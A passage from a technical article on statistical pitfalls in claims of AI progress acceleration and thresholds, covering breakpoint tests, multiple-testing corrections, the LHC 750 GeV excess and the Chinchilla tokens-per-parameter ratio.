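For Epoch AI's 17 points, this comes to about 9.2. If someone had named the date in advance, the usual 5% cutoff for one extra parameter would be 3.84, and a value of 9.2 would have a p-value of about 0.2%.

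But the program tried 5,000 dates and kept the best one. Even when the true trend is straight, random errors will make some date look like a break. The breakpoint also has no meaning if there is no break, so the standard theory behind the 3.84 cutoff doesn't apply.

Donald Andrews worked out corrected cutoffs in 1993. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003), he fixed an error in one part of the table and recalculated the rest with ten times as many simulations.

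| Dates searched | 5% cutoff, one parameter changes | 5% cutoff, two change |
|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| Middle 20% of the data | 6.40 | 9.13 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 80% | 9.11 | 12.17 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

Researchers don't search for a break near the ends of the date range because a kink just before the last point can always fit that point perfectly. Epoch AI searched for a break between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates, so the cutoff is 9.11. Its result only just passes.

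Andrews's cutoffs are somewhat too strict for a kink. They apply to a parameter that switches value, which is closer to a jump. A search for a kink involves fewer truly different attempts, because moving a kink by a month hardly changes the line, while moving a jump that far can put a model on the other side of it.

Robert Davies's method measures this directly. As R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope* describes, the program tests for a kink at several dates (ten by default), takes the best p-value and corrects it using all the test statistics. In large samples, the corrected p-value is at most

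p + V·e^(−M²/2)/√(2π)

where p is the best uncorrected p-value, M is the largest test statistic (the square root of the likelihood ratio), and V adds up all the rises and falls in the statistic from one date to the next.

Suppose the statistics at ten dates are 0.8, 1.2, 1.7, 2.1, 2.4, 2.2, 1.8, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6. Then M is 2.4, and the uncorrected p-value is 1.6%. The statistic rises by 1.6 and falls by 1.8, so V is 3.4. The correction adds 7.6 percentage points, which raises the p-value to about 9%, so the result is no longer significant.

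The method gives a cutoff of about 6.8 for a kink in a long series of evenly spaced points when the search covers the middle 80%. Short series need a higher cutoff because the researcher also has to estimate the size of the random errors. Davies (2002) extended the method to that case in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*. For Epoch AI's 17 points, the cutoff is about 8.7 and the p-value is about 4%, roughly twenty times the uncorrected p-value. This is modest evidence against a straight line, but it is not evidence of whether the bend was sharp.

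Ho and colleagues tested how reliably an uncorrected search detects an acceleration. They generated artificial ECI data, fitted the best kinked line and reported an acceleration if the second slope was large enough relative to the first. When the simulated progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. When there was no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. They call the method "fairly ad hoc" and recommend it only for flagging cases that need further study. On the real data, it placed a break in April 2024, with a slope 1.95 times as steep afterwards, just short of the doubling they were looking for.

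### Information criteria and forecasts

Information criteria charge each curve for its constants. With k constants and n points,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where L is the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that the fitted curve gives to the data. Lower is better. AICc is a version of AIC for small samples with a heavier charge, and it usually counts the size of the random errors as another constant. The table applies all three to the 17 ECI records. Epoch AI reported the AIC and BIC of the straight and kinked lines; the other figures follow from its data.

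| Curve | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| Quadratic | 46.1 | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| Line with a kink | 43.6 | 47.0 | 51.1 |

The kinked line ranks first each time, but its AICc is only 0.3 lower than the quadratic's, a difference far too small to choose between them.

AIC and BIC accept a kink too easily because they treat the breakpoint as an ordinary constant. A kink adds two constants, so AIC selects it whenever the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 4. BIC's cutoff is 4.2 with 8 points and 5.4 with 15. All of these are below the corrected cutoff of 6.8 for a long series, and shorter series need a higher one. By Davies's method, BIC could select a kink up to one time in five when 15 evenly spaced points follow a straight line.

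Forecasting is a better test in principle. The researcher fits each curve to the early points, predicts the later ones and compares the errors. A curve that is too flexible follows the noise in the early data and usually predicts badly. But 8 to 15 points leave little to predict. If the first fit needs 5 of 12 points, only 7 remain, and one surprising release can add a large error to several overlapping forecasts. A curve fitted before a sudden break also can't predict it, so the test can favour a break only if enough models come out afterwards.

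### How uncertain the breakpoint is

A claim that progress changed in a particular month needs evidence of a change and an interval for the month. Epoch AI resampled its data 2,000 times and refitted the kinked line each time. The best estimate for the breakpoint was 8 April 2024, but the 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The slope after the break was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the slope before it.

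The post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* similarly estimates the breakpoint in METR's time horizons thousands of times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the points. The middle 90% of the estimates ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024, with a median in April 2024. Removing only a fifth of the data tends to understate the uncertainty, so the true interval is probably wider.

Both intervals end before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The post's author was puzzled because written reasoning seemed the best explanation, but the break came months too early for it.

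The choice of curve may explain the discrepancy. A kinked line has to be continuous, so if reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster progress, the line can reach the higher level only by steepening earlier. In a later ECI analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning model came out, the reasoning line is about 4.7 points above the other and climbs about 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the lines meet seven months earlier, in early February 2024. A narrow interval for the date of a kink can therefore exclude the true date if the real change was a jump.

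### Epoch AI's study of April 2026

Epoch AI's study of April 2026 dealt with several of these problems. It compared eight curves on four metrics:

- ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5.
- The logarithm of METR's time horizon at 50% reliability.
- A mathematics index, which combines MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock version of the AIME competition and results from MathArena.
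- An index from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

The eight curves were a straight line, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models), a line with one kink allowed if BIC favoured it, and five accelerating curves. The accelerating curves were the quadratic, the exponential, the hyperbola, the power law a + b(t + t₀)^p, and the slowly accelerating a + t(b + c·ln t).

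Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways:

1. Only models that set a record on release.
2. The main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
3. The best score available on each day, carried forward until the next record.
4. Daily values on straight lines drawn between records, so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress.

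Epoch AI compared the curves using an expanding window. For ECI, it fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024, measured the errors on later points, then added one observation and repeated the process. It recorded errors at five forecast horizons, with six months as the main one. The first window ended in January 2024 for time horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

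To check how stable the ranking was, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or a continuous tenth of the data for the daily series, and ranked the curves again. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts across ECI, time horizons and mathematics combined. There was a jump between the two lines, and the slope for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. The main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

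Splitting models by type avoids the search for a break date, because each model's type is known at release. But researchers chose this split after noticing that progress had sped up, so it isn't a fully independent prediction. The three metrics aren't independent either, because many of the same models appear in all three datasets, and ECI's benchmarks include MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the mock AIME, which also make up much of the mathematics index.

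Epoch AI gives several caveats of its own:

- Because other curves also did well on single metrics, the study can't fix a precise growth rate.
- The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean. Developers also increased reinforcement learning and the computing power used to answer questions within the same few months.
- The three metrics that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Developers have targeted these areas, and other tasks may not have sped up as much.
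- WeirdML allows five attempts and no external tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a break there.

Epoch AI's later analysis used ECI data from 1 September 2026. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, based on 13 record-setters, and non-reasoning models gained 6, based on 10. The 6-point figure is an average over two very different years. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next non-reasoning record, set by Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, was only 126.5. A year later, GPT-4.5 reached 137.6. Non-reasoning models gained 11 points in that second year, not far below the 14 points a year for reasoning models.

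So part of the speed-up may have begun before reasoning models existed. It may also be an artefact of GPT-4's score, whose 90% interval is 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score was near the bottom of that range, there was no flat year, and the contrast between the two slopes is smaller than it looks.

### Plotting only the record-setters

Using only record-setting models is a natural way to measure the frontier, but it leaves few points, and some of them strongly influence the fit. Of Epoch AI's 17 record-setting models, only GPT-4 came out between April 2022 and January 2024. Dozens of other models came out in those months, but the kinked line was fitted without them.

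Which models count as records also depends on small details of the data. Epoch AI's first test included a single Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 and scored at 132.3, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released that June and scored 130, didn't count as a record. The September 2026 data list two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet does set a record. This changes a point within weeks of the reported breakpoint.

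Record scores also tend to be lucky ones. Suppose every model in a period has the same true capability, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 5 models will score about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of 20 about 3.7. If developers go from 5 releases in one period to 20 in the next, the top score rises by about 1.4 points on average even though no model has improved. A steady increase in releases can therefore make frontier progress appear to accelerate.

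Carrying the record forward each day gives more weight to periods with few releases without adding information. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, so one measurement became about 350 daily values. Treating these as independent would make the results of AIC, BIC and the tests for a break look far more certain than they are. This is why Epoch AI's stability check removed whole blocks of days.

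Fitting all the main releases as well as the records helps, because a real change in the frontier should usually appear in both fits, though perhaps at different dates. The last few records need particular care because little data follows them. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, discussing a strong release in early 2026, that a single model has very little effect on the best estimate of the trend.

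## Correcting for the number of places searched

Suppose a researcher looks for jumps on 200 tasks, with 5 metrics per task and 4 model families. That makes 4,000 curves. If the test for a jump gives a false alarm on 1% of smooth curves, it will report about 40 jumps even when every curve is smooth. A paper showing only the best six would look convincing, but its p-values would be correct only for curves chosen in advance.

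Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that claims of emergent abilities had this problem. They counted at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families in BIG-Bench, and put the total at around a million combinations. Those counts multiply to about 88,000, and most tasks use only a few of the metrics. But even a tenth as many combinations would give about 88 false jumps at a 1% error rate.

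### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false alarm, by dividing the acceptable rate by the number of tests. To keep that rate at 5% with 4,000 tests, a curve needs a p-value below 0.05/4,000, or 1.25 in 100,000. The correction works however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

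The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, set out the steps:

1. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth one with a cutoff of (k/N) × α, where α is the acceptable share of false claims.
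3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its cutoff. Accept that result and all those with smaller p-values.

The table gives an example with ten curves and α = 5%. The four curves not shown have p-values from 0.25 to 0.88.

| Rank k | p-value | Cutoff | At or below cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
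| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.030 | no |

The procedure accepts the first four curves, including the third, which missed its own cutoff. The Bonferroni correction would use a cutoff of 0.005 for every curve and accept only the first.

The 4,000 curves show why the cutoff can rise with k. If the procedure accepts 100 of them, the cutoff at that rank is 0.125%. About five smooth curves in 4,000 would fall below that cutoff by chance, so about 5% of the 100 accepted claims would be false.

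Benjamini-Hochberg suits a shortlist for further study, where a few false leads do little harm, while Bonferroni is better for a headline claim that one ability appeared suddenly. Benjamini-Hochberg's 5% false discovery rate is an average over the whole list, so someone who picks the most alarming of the 100 accepted jumps can't assume that jump has only a 5% chance of being false.

### Tasks that move together

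Curves from the same model family are not independent. If one training run went unusually well, the resulting model may do better on hundreds of tasks. Different metrics applied to the same outputs also tend to agree.

In an extreme case, all 1,000 curves in a family might show a false jump together 1% of the time, and none otherwise. The four families together would still average 40 false jumps per study, but 96% of studies would have none and nearly all the rest would have 1,000. Bonferroni is still valid here but far too strict, because there are effectively only four separate tests. Benjamini-Hochberg is also valid when tests are positively related in a certain way. A version of it that allows any relationship between tests divides the cutoffs by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N, which is about 9 for 4,000 tests.

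Simulation can account for the actual correlations:

1. Fit a smooth curve to every task in every family.
2. Generate artificial scores around those curves, using the real number of test questions. Add a random shift that affects all of a model's tasks together, to represent good and bad training runs.
3. Run the entire search on the artificial scores, including any choice of metric or breakpoint, and record the strongest jump.
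4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The corrected p-value is the share of repetitions whose strongest jump is at least as strong as the real one.

Particle physicists use the same approach. Grosso and colleagues describe a search by the CDF experiment that covered 5,036 distributions of particle mass. To find out how often chance would produce a bump in at least one of them, the physicists ran the whole search on simulated data with no new particle in it.

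A permutation test can shuffle the real scores' deviations from the smooth curve between model sizes. Shuffling the scores themselves would destroy the upward trend as well as the jump. The deviations for all of a model's tasks are moved together, which preserves the correlations between tasks. A family of five models has only 120 possible orders, so the p-value for that family can't go below 0.8%.

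### The breakthroughness score

BIG-Bench's creators ranked tasks in 2022 by a score they called breakthroughness. Schaeffer and colleagues give the formula, which amounts to

breakthroughness = s × (highest score − lowest score)/√(median squared step)

A step is the change in score from one model size to the next. The sign s is +1 if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest score does, and −1 if it comes from a smaller one. A task ranks high if its scores cover a wide range but the typical step is small.

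Because the denominator uses a median, one odd point can increase the range without affecting the typical step.

| Scores (%) at six increasing sizes | Range | Median step | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 22, 21, 23, 22, 24 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 20, 22, 21, 43, 22, 24 | 23 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 20, 22, 21, 23, 22, 44 | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

In the second row, the fourth model scores 43% and the next larger one is back at 22%, which looks more like a testing error than a new ability. The row's breakthroughness is still almost the same as the third row's, and more than twice that of the steady 50-point climb in the last row. Scores near zero can give even more extreme results. A task with scores of 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3% has a breakthroughness of 30.

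Ranking tasks by breakthroughness is a search for the most extreme value. If each of 4,000 curves consists of six scores that differ only by normally distributed noise, about ten curves will have a breakthroughness above 12, and the highest will typically be around 30. The amount of noise doesn't matter because it scales the range and the steps equally. A high breakthroughness should therefore be compared with the highest value in simulated data, not with the value for an average task.

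The same applies to random seeds. Zhao and colleagues found a seed with a sharp jump on their counting task by choosing the one with the highest breakthroughness out of 250.

### The 750 GeV excess

The best-known recent example of the look-elsewhere effect comes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a proton collider near Geneva. Two of its detectors, ATLAS and CMS, record pairs of photons, and physicists plot the number of pairs against their combined mass. Known processes give a smoothly falling curve. A new particle that decays into two photons would add a bump at its own mass. Physicists didn't know what that mass might be, so they scanned a wide range.

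In December 2015, both teams announced a bump near 750 GeV, about 800 times the mass of a proton. Physicists measure the strength of a bump in standard deviations, written σ, and a larger number means a smaller p-value. The local significance is based on the chance of such a large fluctuation at that particular mass, and the global significance on the chance of one anywhere in the search. The ATLAS figures below come from *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), and the CMS figures from Hooper (2023), in *What Makes A Discovery?*

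| Detector | Local significance | Global significance |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3.9σ (1 in 21,000) | 2.1σ (1 in 56) |
| CMS | 3.4σ (1 in 3,000) | 1.6σ (1 in 18) |

The ratio of the global to the local probability is called the trial factor. Here it is about 370 for ATLAS and 160 for CMS. For a scan over a continuous range with one fitted signal strength, *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (2010) gives the approximation

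trial factor ≈ 1 + 1.25 × R × Z

where R is the effective number of independent regions in the range and Z is the local significance. R depends on the width of the bump the physicists are looking for, because two positions closer together than that width hardly count as separate places. The factor also grows with significance. With R = 5.6, it is 22 at 3σ and 36 at 5σ. Scanning a scaling curve for an unknown breakpoint is the same kind of search.

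Many theorists were impressed that two detectors had found a bump in the same place. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) argued that one detector could fix the mass and the other could then test it with no look-elsewhere penalty, and called the result "strong evidence for new physics". Hooper works through a version of this argument with the later figures, multiplying the global probability from ATLAS by the local one from CMS to get about 5 in a million.

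That product exaggerates the evidence, because other pairs of results, such as a weaker bump at ATLAS and a stronger one at CMS, would have looked just as impressive. The chance that two independent p-values have a product of q or less is q(1 − ln q), or about 7 in 100,000 here.

Even that correction covers only one type of search. As Hooper points out, physicists have carried out many thousands of searches at the LHC. Across 10,000 searches, his 5 in a million would become a 5% chance of a match this good in at least one of them, and 7 in 100,000 would become about 50%.

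Theorists meanwhile wrote many papers explaining the new particle. Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, modelled how the number of papers grew. He assumed that interest and the supply of unused ideas both decline with time, and fitted his model to the papers from the first 50 days. It predicted about 271 papers by the start of June and 304 by September. Hooper puts the eventual number at roughly 500.

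The bump disappeared in 2016. By that summer, ATLAS had nearly five times as much data as in 2015, and CMS had collected about four times as much new data as it had in 2015. *High mass searches in CMS and ATLAS* (2017) reports that neither experiment found a significant excess. The largest bump in the new CMS data was at 620 GeV, with a local significance of 2.4σ to 2.7σ depending on the type of particle assumed. Its significance fell below 1σ after correcting for the number of places searched, according to *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016).

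### What five sigma is for

Particle physicists customarily claim a discovery only at 5σ. Grosso and colleagues trace the argument for this threshold to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who wanted to know why so many newly announced particles failed to reappear. He estimated that physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, mostly by looking at graphs.

| Significance | Chance for one bump | Expected in 100,000 bumps | Expected in 4,000 scaling curves |
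|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 1 in 44 | 2,300 | 91 |
| 3σ | 1 in 740 | 135 | 5 |
| 4σ | 1 in 32,000 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 | 0.001 |

At that rate, chance would produce a 5σ bump about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld concluded that a much weaker bump was only a reason to repeat the experiment.

GAME, a program from the same period, hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred graphs simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to try it picked two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own. AI researchers could run the same test by mixing a real scaling curve with 19 simulated smooth ones. A colleague who hasn't seen the data would have a 5% chance of picking the real one by luck.

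The 5σ standard also protects against errors unrelated to searching. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, notes that if physicists have underestimated the dominant uncertainty by a factor of 2, a 5σ result is really 2.5σ, and its p-value is about 20,000 times larger. The standard also allows for prior doubt about a claim, though Lyons considers a single threshold for every search too crude. He would accept 3σ for a process that established theory predicts, but would want more than 8σ for neutrinos travelling faster than light.

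Copying particle physics' five-sigma threshold into AI research would be a mistake. A scaling curve with eight models can't show how often extreme errors occur, so a p-value of 1 in 3.5 million would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the noise. A changed prompt or a different mixture of training data can also create a jump of any size.

### Choices made after seeing the data

Bonferroni requires a count of the tests, but running only one test can still be a search, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. A researcher may look at the data, choose one sensible analysis and report it honestly. If different data would have led to a different but equally sensible analysis, the p-value is too small.

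One of their examples is a study that linked men's arm size and social class to their views on redistributing wealth. When the researchers used a set of questions from Denmark, the expected pattern was not significant among the American subjects. It became significant after they removed two questions that seemed unreliable in America. They may have had a good reason for removing the questions, but if the full set had already given the expected result, they might have had no reason to look for unreliable ones.

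A researcher studying AI progress might choose among five metrics, four starting dates and three rules for including models, which gives 60 possible analyses. After seeing that the trend bends more clearly without models from before 2023, the researcher can find a respectable reason to leave them out. Gelman (2016) adds that disclosing every analysis run isn't enough, because a p-value's validity also depends on what the researcher would have done with different data.

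Choosing the analysis in advance solves the problem. When the data are already public, the best alternative is to run all the reasonable analyses and report the spread. METR gave such a range for one of the accelerations reported in 2026. For the 60 analyses above, a useful report would contain:

- the list of choices, with a reason for including each one
- the estimated change in slope from every combination, including those that show no change
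- the choices that affect the answer most.

If 12 of the 60 analyses are significant at the 5% level, that is more than the 3 expected by chance. But all 60 use much of the same data, so one chance fluctuation could make many of them significant together. To check for this, the researcher can run all 60 on many simulated datasets with a straight trend and count how often at least 12 are significant.

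Agreement between analyses doesn't rule out chance either. In *Re-examining the significance of the 750 GeV diphoton excess at ATLAS* (January 2016), Kavanagh tried a range of formulas for the smooth background under the 750 GeV bump. The significance stayed close to the one ATLAS had reported, even with more complicated formulas. The bump was a fluctuation in the data, so changing the analysis couldn't remove it.

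Rechecking a trend after each new release is another form of search, and it is easy to overlook. If someone applies an ordinary 5% test after each of 20 equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 25%. Grosso and colleagues describe a method that avoids this increase by using e-values. For each new batch, the analyst divides the probability of the data under a stated alternative, such as a doubled slope, by their probability under the null model. The analyst multiplies these ratios together across batches and reports a change only if the product reaches 20. Under the null model, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. But the analyst must choose the alternative before each batch arrives.

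### Exploring first and confirming later

Corrections this strict can hide real effects. A jump strong enough to reach 3σ on average passes a 1% test about 75% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 4,000 curves, the cutoff is about 4.2σ, and the same jump passes only 11% of the time.

The discovery of the top quark shows how physicists dealt with this. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* recounts that researchers on two experiments got p-values of around 1 in 1,000 and decided this was too weak to claim a discovery. After collecting about twice as much data, they repeated the analysis, got p-values of 1 and 2 in a million, and announced the particle, so the strict standard only delayed the discovery.

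AI researchers can use a lenient test to find possible thresholds and a strict one to confirm them. Grosso and colleagues recommend this approach for broad searches in physics, provided the second test uses independent data.

1. Bonferroni alone would find about 2 of them. A 1% test finds about 15, along with 40 false ones.
2. The researcher gives these 55 candidates ten times as many questions as before, all of them new. This adds about 14% to the original amount of testing.
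3. Bonferroni for 55 tests requires a p-value below 0.09%. If the limited number of questions was the main source of error, the real jumps now average more than 9σ and nearly all 15 pass. The chance that any false one passes is under 4%.

The gain comes from using the new measurements to test only a short list of candidates. Exploring on half of the original questions and confirming on the other half would find only about 7% of the real jumps, fewer than Bonferroni finds with all the questions.

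Testing the same model on new questions can't rule out a lucky training run, because the model will do well on those too. To rule that out, the researcher has to fix the metric and the expected location of the jump, then train models with new seeds or test another model family. For the largest models, that may mean waiting for the next family to come out.

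## Testing claimed critical ratios and constants

Some threshold claims rest on a special number, such as 20 training tokens per parameter or 250 poisoned documents. The number may describe how models learn, or it may only describe the experiments that produced it. Four questions help to tell which:

1. How many digits do we know? A value of 20 that could be 14 or 30 has barely one.
2. Does the number stay the same when model size, data and architecture change?
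3. Does it depend on an arbitrary unit? A token, for example, is whatever piece of text the tokenizer (the program that splits text up) makes it.
4. Does a derivation give the number, as Planck's theory gives 2π⁵/15 for the radiation constant?

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a good test case because researchers have examined it more closely than any other claimed critical ratio or constant.

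### How Hoffmann and colleagues obtained 20

A developer with a fixed computing budget C has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Since C is about 6ND for N parameters and D tokens, doubling one halves the other. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind to find the choice with the lowest loss. They analysed the results in three ways:

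1. They trained each model size for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.
2. They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, trained models of several sizes on each, and fitted a parabola to the losses. The bottom of the parabola marks the best size.
3. They fitted one formula to all the final losses, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and calculated the best size from it.

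In each case, the best model size N scales as C^a. The best ratio D/N equals C/(6N²), so it scales as C^(1−2a) and is constant only if a is 0.5.

| Method | Estimate of a | Reported 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| 2. Parabolas | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| 3. Formula | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

The first method gives ratios between 20 and 22 for models from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters, but the uncertainty is larger than that range suggests. Suppose the ratio were exactly 20 at the second method's largest compute budget. That method's interval for the exponent a would still allow any ratio from 14 to 30 at the budget of Chinchilla, the model DeepMind then trained to test the result.

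Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, which corresponds to ratios from 60 down to 20 tokens per parameter. They chose 70 billion for Chinchilla, partly for computational efficiency. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, which had used the same compute at about 1 token per parameter. This was good evidence that a ratio of 20 is better than 1, but it didn't test 20 against 10 or 40.

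### What the replication found

The third method disagreed with the other two, and its interval was suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 245 of the runs from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They then refitted the formula without five outliers.

| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
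| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 |
| New fit | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 2085.4 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

The new fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the first two methods, while the original implied about 70. The 2022 paper also rounded α and β to 0.34 and 0.28, which widened the gap. At Chinchilla's budget, the formula gives 59 tokens per parameter with the unrounded constants and 93 with the rounded ones. Anyone who quotes a constant derived from a fitted formula should therefore check how sensitive it is to rounding.

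The new 80% interval for a was about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the original. An interval as narrow as the original would have required around 600,000 training runs. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors traced the problem to the fitting program, which had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped too early, including on every resampled dataset, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and seemed to agree.

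*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data and found an interval about 0.045 wide around a central value of 0.50. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each refit from the first result, a common shortcut.

The parabola method fits a symmetrical curve to a loss curve that is usually steeper on one side, so it puts the minimum in the wrong place, especially if the tested sizes are off-centre. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied the method to Meta's published data for Llama 3. It overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60% compared with a fitted formula. With compute fixed, that also makes the model too small by a factor of 1.6, so the ratio of tokens to parameters is 2.6 times too high. When they removed the off-centre and nearly flat curves,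 the two methods agreed.

### A shallow minimum

An error of that size wastes little compute, about 6.5% of the training budget by Czech and colleagues' estimate. The formula from the 2024 refit gives similar results at Chinchilla's budget, where the best ratio is about 18. The table shows how much compute a developer could have saved by reaching the same loss with the best ratio.

| Tokens per parameter | Compute wasted |
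|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 20 | under 0.1% |
| 40 | 5% |
| 60 | 12% |
| 100 | 22% |

The shallow minimum makes the ratio hard to measure. On this formula, lowering the ratio from 20 to 10 raises the loss by 0.0009, or about 0.05%. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) estimates more roughly, from the Chinchilla graphs, that halving or doubling the ratio raises the loss by about 0.3%. Small differences in tuning or random seeds can hide effects of this size.

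The ratio also applies only to getting the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Why the 2020 estimate disagreed

Two years before Chinchilla, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found no constant ratio of tokens to parameters. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens, so the ratio would fall by two-thirds with each tenfold increase in compute. Their exponent a was 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates).

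Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to find the cause. They reproduced the OpenAI result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed the procedure one step at a time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

| Change, added to those above | Estimate of a | Range of best ratios |
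|---|---|---|
| None (OpenAI's procedure) | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to the length of training | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model size | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The learning rate, which sets how large each update is, rises from zero during an initial period called the warmup. OpenAI's warmup was so long that small models had to train on extra tokens to finish it. The last layer matters because it accounts for up to 90% of the computation in the smallest models but only about 10% in the larger ones.

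Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, but Porian and colleagues found that changing it made little difference. In their final step, they returned to a constant learning rate and still got an exponent close to 0.5.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a related conclusion by simulation. They used Chinchilla's formula to generate losses for models in OpenAI's size range, and left out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. The resulting exponent was close to 0.73, so the two apparently conflicting laws could both describe the same models.

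This kind of explanation is more convincing than a new measurement alone because it shows how to reproduce the old result as well as the new one. It also shows that a steady trend can come from an error that shrinks as models grow. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested this by distorting the parameter counts in the Chinchilla data. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant as compute grew, while adding the same number to every count made it drift with compute. The actual ambiguity in the parameter counts, up to 15.2% for a single model, left the ratio near 20.

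### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly find lower ratios. The models in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) did best at 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two large collections of web text, with every data selection method tested. The best ratio showed no trend with compute. Wang (2026) reports a ratio of about 10.5 for nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open training program, after testing six model depths at each of four compute budgets. Better data may be part of the reason, since Besiroglu and colleagues mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek found a lower ratio best for higher-quality text.

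The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends slightly on architecture. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), models that pass text through the same layers more than once did best with slightly more tokens per stored parameter than ordinary models.

Other results cast doubt on whether the ratio is constant at all. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that Chinchilla's formula wrongly treats the effects of model size and data as independent. They use

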